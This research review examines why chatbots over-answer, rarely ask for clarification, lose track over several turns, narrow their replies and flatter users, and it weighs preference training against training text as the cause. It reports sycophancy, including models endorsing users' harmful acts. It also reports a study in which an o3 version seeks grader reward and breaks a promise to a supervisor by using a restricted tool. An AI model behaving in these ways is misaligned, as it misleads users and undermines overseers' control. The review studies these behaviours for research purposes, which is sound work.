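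GPT-3.5 was acting out a role in these tests. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots in their ordinary role as assistants, using logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant.

The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the human assistants did so in 5%. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots but in only 3% with human assistants. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. In WildChat, 12% of first turns signaled a failure of understanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of signaling another.

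The paper's summary also states that the models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification. That figure compares chatbots (2% of turns) with the people using them (6%). The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, so the chatbots asked as often as humans in the same role. The conversations differ in other ways, and the researchers caution against comparing the collections directly. The differences in follow-ups and excess material are large enough to be more convincing.

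In these logs the chatbots used more acknowledgements than people did, whereas GPT-3.5 had used far fewer in the role-play. The definition had changed, so an opening such as "I understand" now counted even when a long answer followed. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues argue that such openings give users a false sense of being understood.

They also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A trained forecasting model predicted whether the user would later need to follow up, clarify or correct something. A chatbot passed if it asked the appropriate kind of question when such a need was predicted, and otherwise just answered. Seven chatbots, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, averaged 23%, while random choice would score 33%. The chatbots were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

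Although the models asked for clarification only 2% of the time, they may have been right to answer directly in some of the other cases. In RIFTS, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a message that needs clarification, yet a list of common causes would satisfy many people. The forecaster was also weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues don't attribute the differences entirely to post-training either. They point out that models already lean towards following instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because web text contains so many instructional articles.

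### Getting lost over several turns

A chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess, and a wrong guess can spoil the rest of the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, a model playing the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn.

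Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including coding, math and summarizing documents, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Performance fell even though the models had several attempts. A conversation ended in success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and a wrong early guess was not itself penalized.

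Early guesses made the models' later replies worse. Laban and colleagues found that the models proposed full solutions too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than those of the other models, and their performance deteriorated just as badly. Performance in the models' best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, so a loss of ability alone does not explain the poorer results.

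One would expect these habits if raters had rewarded complete, immediate answers. But Laban and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so they can't tell where the habits came from. They also didn't test people, who might guess early too if they received a math problem one fact at a time, though many would presumably ask how many snowballs Jay needs.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide some support for this. They trained small models to give the same answers when a request was split across a conversation as when it was given complete, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. The ability was already there,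 but the result doesn't show which part of the original training had kept the models from using it in conversation.

Newer models show a smaller gap. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied questions that models answer using retrieved documents. The highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 F1 points when the question arrived in pieces.

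Recent models are also still poor at judging when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on database and software tasks with information missing. When given all the information in advance, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask a human, the best solved 38%. On the software tasks, the models solved 64–88% with all the information, and the best solved 12% when they had to decide whether to ask. The models were working as agents on long tasks, so results may differ in ordinary chat.

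In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and an AI worked together on a task. The AI often failed to clarify what it meant even after its partner asked, and it kept assumptions that the partner had already corrected. *NC-Bench* (2026) found that models often keep elaborating when a user tries to close a topic. When asked to repeat what they had just said, the seven models it tested did so for 35.7% of requests on average in the basic set of tests, and most of their failures were paraphrases. The elaboration fits a preference for complete answers, but the paraphrasing may not, since *NC-Bench* suggests that developers had fine-tuned the models against repetition.

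Not every recent model asks too few questions. On the database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Gemini found a fair share of the missing information, but its questions were broad or badly aimed. Preference training could explain this too, if Google's raters or their instructions had come to favor questions. But because preference training could lead a model to ask either too many questions or too few, we can't use it to predict which will happen without knowing the preferences, and developers of commercial models seldom publish them.

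### Length and style in reward models

Preference training may also reward the look of a thorough answer, since 45% of chatbot turns contain excess material. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. To isolate a feature, they had a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the result back to normal. This produced a pair of rewritten replies that differed mainly in that feature. For instance, the vague version of an answer about exercise claims that it helps with weight and supports health, while the specific version explains how it lowers inflammation.

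The researchers tested four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. They also asked three people to choose between the replies in each of 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

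Some of this comes from the data that the four reward models learned from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two replies had a list, that reply won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have strengthened these tendencies. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

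People in the test slightly disliked the exaggerated features, but a reward model scored them higher, so a chatbot trained on its scores could become wordier and vaguer than the raters wanted. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse, the reward model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which links part of the bias to the preference data. They did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so the effect on conversation is still an inference.

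### Raters' taste for familiar text

Preference training might also explain why chatbots repeat themselves. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's replies mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to what they call typicality bias, in which raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when it is no better. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have encountered before and tend to think more highly of text that is easy to read.

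They model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_base(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the reply and α is the strength of the bias. The log-probability of the reply under a base model stands in for familiarity, because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. With this reward in the formula for π_new, the factor exp(β × α × log π_base) is the same as π_base raised to the power αβ. Multiplied by the π_base already in the formula, it gives

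π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × r_true(x, y))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Verbalized Sampling* writes the exponent as 1 + α/β, because its β multiplies the penalty for drift instead of dividing it.

Suppose three replies are equally good and start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bias, training leaves these probabilities unchanged. With αβ = 1, it squares each one and rescales the results to sum to one, giving about 66%, 24% and 11%. With αβ = 4, the most familiar reply reaches 92%.

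Even a chatbot that always gives the most common human reply therefore varies less than people do. If half of all people would open with sympathy, a quarter with a question and a quarter with a joke, the chatbot would open with sympathy every time. This lack of variety may partly explain why a quarter of the turns in one set of simulated telephone calls began with "absolutely". Typicality bias doesn't by itself make questions rarer, though, because it would make the model ask more often in situations where most people would ask.

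To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two large base models was used to calculate the probabilities. At α = 0.57, raters would prefer a reply whose log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the other's in about 57% of comparisons.

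This is good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but it doesn't establish how far training narrows a model's replies. The researchers estimated α from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token reply. So their α can't be used directly in the exponent. Equally correct replies may also differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear reply could easily be both more helpful and more probable.

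Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method meant to restore variety. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, for example, instead of a single joke. On a scale where 100% is maximum variety, the score rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 58.8%, so most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

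*Verbalized Sampling* also tests conversation by having models play people being persuaded to donate to charity. With the new prompt, their donations were closer to those of real participants, and in one example the simulated person offered ten cents and then decided to keep the money for groceries. The models' wording was still more complex than people's. These results suggest that trained models can still give varied replies when prompted differently, but they don't show that raters' preferences had made such replies less common.

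Other research suggests that rewarding preferred replies is at most one of several causes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random with set probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. Given that task 200 times, GPT-4o answered A every time, although it could state the right percentages when asked. The task is much simpler than conversation, but it allows narrowing to be measured exactly, as the distance between the requested and actual proportions, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch).

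Jang and colleagues measured this distance at each training stage of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SFT added nearly as much as DPO. In Mistral 7B v0.3, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, the distance rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned one. Narrowing can evidently begin before any rater has compared two replies. However, SFT does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model's output can be either less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

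## Why chatbots agree with users more than people do

Agreement with the user is the most closely studied habit that researchers attribute to preference training. They usually call it sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with or affirms a user more than the facts or sound judgment support. Early tests checked whether a model would accept false factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it rejects the user's claim but affirms the user's action.

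### Endorsing what users have done

A Reddit user described leaving bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without trash bins and asked whether this was wrong. A human commenter said it was, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o supported the visitor and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. They measured how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that openly took a position. People endorsed the action in 39% of these replies, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher.

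The article's abstract says that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans. Taken literally, that would put the models at about 58%. But the counts in a 2025 preprint with the same title, also by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), put them between 77.2% and 94.3%, with an average of 87%. The gap is therefore in percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. (The article gives the gap on advice questions as 49 in its summary and 48 in its results.)

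The rate leaves out replies that were neutral or only implied approval, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies and 68% of the human ones. The preprint's counts also allow a comparison over all replies:

| Who replied | Openly endorsed the action | Openly disapproved | Endorsements as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 1.8% | 91.3% |
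| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 3.9% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.6% | 7.1% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.0% | 3.2% | 77.2% |
| Average of all 11 models | 25.0% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

The 11 models differed from people more consistently in how rarely they criticized users than in how often they praised them. None openly disapproved in more than about 7% of its replies. Mistral 7B endorsed users slightly less often than people did, but still scored 77.2% because it almost never disapproved.

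The human replies are an imperfect baseline. Nearly all were top-voted Reddit comments, with a few answers from professional columnists. Strangers writing under pseudonyms risk little by being blunt, and other readers may upvote bluntness. People advising a friend would probably endorse more and criticize less, so the gap between chatbots and ordinary conversation may be smaller than 48 points.

The second comparison used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the community. But the 0% follows from how the researchers chose the posts, and a model that picked verdicts at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. Showing a bias towards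 posters would also require posts where the community had found the poster blameless. Cheng and colleagues report similar results when paid online workers supplied the human judgments. This reduces the concern that Reddit's norms are peculiar, but the selection problem remains.

They also collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as a plan to lie about when the writer had sent some documents. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a position, ranging from 21.6% for a Qwen model to 70.7% for DeepSeek-V3. They had no human comparison, and some of these rates are based on few replies. GPT-5's rate was 56.6%, but it took a position in only 502 of 6,421 replies, so it openly endorsed 4.4% of the statements.

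### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

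After the live chat, people who had talked to the supportive version rated themselves more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (about 25%), and were less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by 0.49 points (about 10%). The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%. Participants in that experiment also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

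Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model in the experiments that varied only the AI's replies. Neither a warm, informal tone nor attributing the reply to a person rather than an AI significantly affected how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

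The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism. The two versions of GPT-4o also differed more from each other than an ordinary chatbot would from a sensible adviser, who would rarely condemn everything the user did. It is also unsurprising that people prefer a chatbot that backs them to one that calls them immoral.

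This comparison is relevant to preference training, however, because a rater may well have to choose between a reply that supports the user and one that doesn't. If the rater is also the user, the experiments suggest that they will often choose the supportive reply.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

Sharma and colleagues were the first to analyze this link in detail, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and examined the preferences used to train such systems. A reply that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. The study showed that the preferences were biased towards agreement, but left open how much training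 would strengthen that bias.

Shapira and colleagues answer that question for the idealized training described by the formula for π_new. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A(x, y) equal 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They prove that

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive when agreeing replies tend to have a larger weight exp(β × r) than correcting ones. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among high-reward replies.

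Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreement earns a reward of 1.0, a correction earns 0.6, and β = 2. The new probability of agreement is

0.3 × exp(2 × 1.0) / (0.3 × exp(2 × 1.0) + 0.7 × exp(2 × 0.6)) ≈ 2.22 / (2.22 + 2.32) ≈ 0.49

Training with β = 2 has raised agreement from 30% to 49%, even though a reward gap of 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model means that raters prefer the agreeing reply in only 60% of comparisons. With β = 4, the same gap would raise agreement to 68%. The increase also depends on the starting model. If it had agreed 1% of the time, training with β = 2 would raise this to only 2%, so a model that reliably corrects a certain error is fairly unlikely to start agreeing with it often.

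When training is strong (large β), comparing average rewards can wrongly predict that agreement will fall. Suppose every correction still earns 0.6, nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0.4, and the tenth earns 2.0. Agreeing replies now average 0.56, less than the corrections. With β = 2, agreement nevertheless rises to 49%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few top-scoring replies. With β = 0.1, it falls very slightly.

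Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to a correction. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing reply is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings from users produce more sycophantic chatbots than ratings from independent workers, but they haven't tested this.

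Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

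In a second experiment, an SFT model wrote N replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Increasing N has an effect similar to increasing β. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had received higher rewards in the first test, and rarer on the others. This is roughly what one would expect from any selection by reward, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had measured the reward gap on a different model's replies. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, which fits the theory more directly.

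#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, with

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the first example m₁ / m₀ is exp(0.8), so λ is 0.4. The penalty lowers the reward for agreeing to 0.6, the same as for correcting, so the probability of agreement stays at 30%. Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty leaves the rest of the trained model's behavior closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

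The penalty doesn't reduce the original 30%. It also requires a detector for agreement and knowledge of which prompts contain a false belief, because a chatbot should still agree with users who are right. The detector might mistake a neutral reply for agreement, and a model could learn to exploit such errors in training. When a user asks about a family quarrel, there may be no established fact that shows the user's view is false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a model chose the best of several replies.

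### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of excessive agreement is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit these effects. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

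In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

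An invented example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 points higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.5 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, corrections still score 0.3 points higher overall, and with β = 2 agreement falls from 30% to 19%. If user ratings make up 30%, agreement scores 0.1 points higher and rises from 30% to 34%. User ratings can therefore cause training to increase agreement even if they are useful in other respects.

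User preferences also influenced the decision to launch. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". The company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future launches, even when user metrics look good.

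These accounts come from people who could see the training data and the reward signals, which outside researchers can rarely see. But they are not a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that lacked only the user ratings. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

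GPT-4o was also agreeable before the update. The November 2024 version, which Cheng and colleagues tested, endorsed the user in 91.3% of the advice replies that took a position. User ratings may explain why the behavior became extreme in April 2025, but they can't explain why it was already so common five months earlier.

### Agreement before preference training

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training comes from models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It made nine comparisons, measuring for each family how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user argued against it, how often it agreed with the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and how it responded to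 requests for personal advice.

The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. On personal advice, for example, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after SFT, and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

The theory of Shapira and colleagues can accommodate some of this. It describes how preference training changes the rate of agreement, whatever the starting rate and its cause. It also predicts small changes when the rate is already close to 100%. SmolLM3's answers matched the user's opinion 91.8% of the time after SFT. The reward gap and β that raised agreement from 30% to 49% in the example would raise a rate of 92% only to 96%.

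But a ceiling can't explain the results on correct answers, where the three models scored only 50.9% to 60.5% after SFT. Preference training lowered two of the scores by more than five points and raised the third by 3.3. The decreases are especially surprising because Yang and colleagues found signs of a bias towards agreement in the preference data. In each model family, they identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, and the preferred replies activated it more strongly on average than the rejected ones. Perhaps the bias was too weak to matter, or applied more to opinions and advice than to arguments about facts.

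An earlier round of preference training may still have contributed. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples, so a small model could pick up a habit from those examples that raters had encouraged in a larger model. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the developers of the larger models don't publish their training data.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages. When a multiple-choice question came with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", even base models shifted towards B. They also gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. But when the user merely objected to an answer they had already given, the base models mostly kept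 it. After post-training, models abandoned correct answers more often, as some chatbots did in the arithmetic tests. In Tülu 3, this was most common straight after SFT, and DPO reduced it.

Some deference to the user thus comes from pretraining and some from SFT. In both studies, preference training raised deference in some cases and lowered it in others. But the studies used small open models, so their results don't rule out a larger effect in a commercial chatbot trained on ratings from millions of users.

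### Rewards for accuracy

Preference training does not inherently make chatbots sycophantic, because its effect on agreement depends on the reward. A reward for accuracy should reduce agreement. In the simplest case of the formula, where a correction earns 1.0 and agreement earns 0.6, training with β = 2 lowers agreement from 30% to 16%. Real reward models often favor corrections too. Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available ones did so on 60–70% of the prompts they tested. OpenAI's primary reward signal apparently also favored corrections before April 2025.

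But accuracy can be rewarded only where someone can check the answer. The last training stage of OLMo 3 was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, without raters. Yang and colleagues found that the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during this stage, more than in any earlier stage. Nobody knows why. Rewarding correct answers to math problems wouldn't directly reduce its agreement about politics, but that doesn't explain an increase.

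One possible reason is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to look for what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its replies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version from late in the run answered 4.

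To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that a grader rewards finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. Any difference in behavior between the copies must then come from this swap.

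In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so whether the later version kept its promise depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

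To check the method, the researchers also trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which party each model favored, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work.

Learning to please a grader can conflict with learning to agree with users, as it did over the odd number, but the two coincide when users supply the ratings, as in the GPT-4o update. On programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided more often with the grader when it conflicted with users or developers. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so this training run doesn't seem to have made the model more deferential to users in general. However, the experiments didn't cover ordinary chat, where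 Højmark and colleagues note that a model might still rely on simple habits that satisfy users, even if it reasons about graders in programming tasks.

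## The view that the training text causes the differences

Yang and colleagues found that small open models agreed with users nearly as much after SFT as after preference training, so at least one habit can form before any rater compares two replies. An earlier cause may be the text that models learn from. Pretraining uses mostly written text, which contains a great deal of explanation and little everyday talk. The example dialogues in SFT then teach the model only the assistant's side of a conversation.

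### Little speech in the pretraining text

People who write web pages can't see when a reader is confused, so they explain everything in advance, and they delete their hesitations before publishing. A model that learned mainly from such pages might well write long, finished turns and rarely say "uh-huh", as GPT-4 and Claude did when Mayor and colleagues had them simulate telephone calls. But training on written text evidently doesn't force a model to be long-winded, because Vicuna and Wayfarer, whose base models also learned mostly from it, kept their turns nearly as short as people's.

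Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024), in *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, tested the ability to recognize when a listener could start to speak, which writing hardly exercises. They took 55 turns, about 28 minutes of talk, from recorded conversations between American students and played them to 118 people. Each person heard about half of the turns and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever a response seemed possible. A gap between two words counted as an opportunity to speak if the proportion of responses there exceeded 30%. Seven language models received the same turns as text, one word at a time, and had to decide after each word whether a listener could respond.

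GPT-4o did best, but still poorly, with an F1 of 0.15. It found about 15% of the opportunities, and about 15% of its predictions were right. No other model scored above 0.07. A small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 found 92% of the opportunities by predicting one at almost every gap, but only 3.4% of its predictions were right, so opportunities must have occurred at roughly one gap in thirty. At that rate, predicting one at every gap would score about 0.07.

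The listeners could hear intonation, while the models saw only words. Umair and colleagues don't think this explains the gap, because people in a 2006 experiment could still predict the ends of turns after researchers had flattened the pitch of the recordings. Flattened speech keeps its rhythm, though, which a plain transcript loses. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when*, an article from the researchers' university, attributes the failure to the lack of transcribed conversation in the training text. But the experiment didn't vary the training text, and the paper mentions other possible causes, such as poor prompts. In a companion study, *Do LLMs Model Spoken Dialogue Accurately?*, the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on transcripts of 5 or 28 conversations. The models learned to take account of who was speaking but sometimes invented transitions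 between turns. Twenty-eight conversations are too few to show much about what training on a large amount of transcribed speech would do.

A later test on the same recordings weakens the explanation. In *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, Umair and de Ruiter (2026) set a lower threshold, so that 16.2% of positions counted as opportunities. They scored the models with F0.5, a variant of F1 that penalizes false alarms more than misses. Saying yes after every word would score about 0.19. The best of six open models scored 0.22 when prompted for a judgment, and a Llama model fine-tuned on the task scored 0.27 at best.

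They then stopped asking for a judgment. After each word, they had the Llama model write 25 possible continuations of the turn, and they measured how much these differed in meaning:

U = −(1/K) × Σᵤ log Σᵥ exp(Sᵤᵥ / τ)

K is the number of continuations, Sᵤᵥ is the similarity in meaning between continuations u and v, and τ controls how much the closest pairs count. U is higher when the continuations differ more. The researchers used a simple rule that predicted an opportunity wherever U changed abruptly from one word to the next. Across 2,304 settings, the average F0.5 was 0.545 and the lowest was 0.385. When they replaced U with measures based on word probabilities, the same rule scored about 0.32.

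So the continuations from a model trained mostly on writing contained useful information about when a listener could speak, although such models could hardly use it when asked directly. More speech in the training text might still improve on 0.545, but a lack of speech can't be the whole reason for the poor results in 2024.

### Changing the training text

The most direct test is to train otherwise similar models on different text. In *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Conversational Language Competence in Data-Efficient LLMs*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch in English, French and Mandarin. For each language, they trained one model on conversation, one on written text and one on a mixture. The English training sets contained about 10 million words. The researchers then tested whether the models could tell a genuine piece of conversation from an altered copy. In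 one pair, a speaker says "you should go to new york" and continues with either "well when they open" or "oh when they open". In others, the researchers had moved an "uh".

The models trained on conversation recognized the genuine version more often than those trained on written text, and did about as well as standard models trained on far more data. This is good evidence that the choice of training text affects how well a model handles the small words of conversation. But these models only scored existing sentences, which is easier than producing an "oh" in the right place.

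Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on transcripts from a collection of 1,656 video calls and had it continue conversations. The share of turns that only gave feedback, such as "yeah" or "ok", rose from 12.8% to 35.5%, compared with 24.0% for the people in the calls. In a French model, it rose from 3.0% to 41.8%, compared with 21.0% for people. Training on speech makes a model sound more like speech, but the model doesn't simply reproduce the rates in its training text. There is also no single human rate to aim for, since feedback made up only 11.2% of turns in a collection of English telephone calls.

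Recorded conversation is too scarce for developers to train a large model on speech alone. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of voice chatbots, reports that even the 7 million hours of speech used to train the voice model Moshi make it hard to match what models learn from text, so developers usually start with a text model and add speech to it. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes synthetic dialogue as a widely adopted solution to the shortage. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the part of Llama 3 that processes speech on about 15 million hours of recordings, but used synthetic replies in its spoken-dialogue training data. A voice assistant trained on a great deal of human speech may therefore still have learned how to reply from machine-written text.

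### Early chatbots trained on dialogue

Before ChatGPT, developers had trained some chatbots mainly on written conversation. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, report that Google trained Meena on social-media conversations and Facebook trained BlenderBot on Reddit. Google trained LaMDA, a later chatbot, on a broader mixture of dialogue and web documents, then fine-tuned it on human ratings. OpenAI went further by using RLHF to train ChatGPT. When someone asked ChatGPT for its favorite sport, it replied that as a language model it had no personal preferences.

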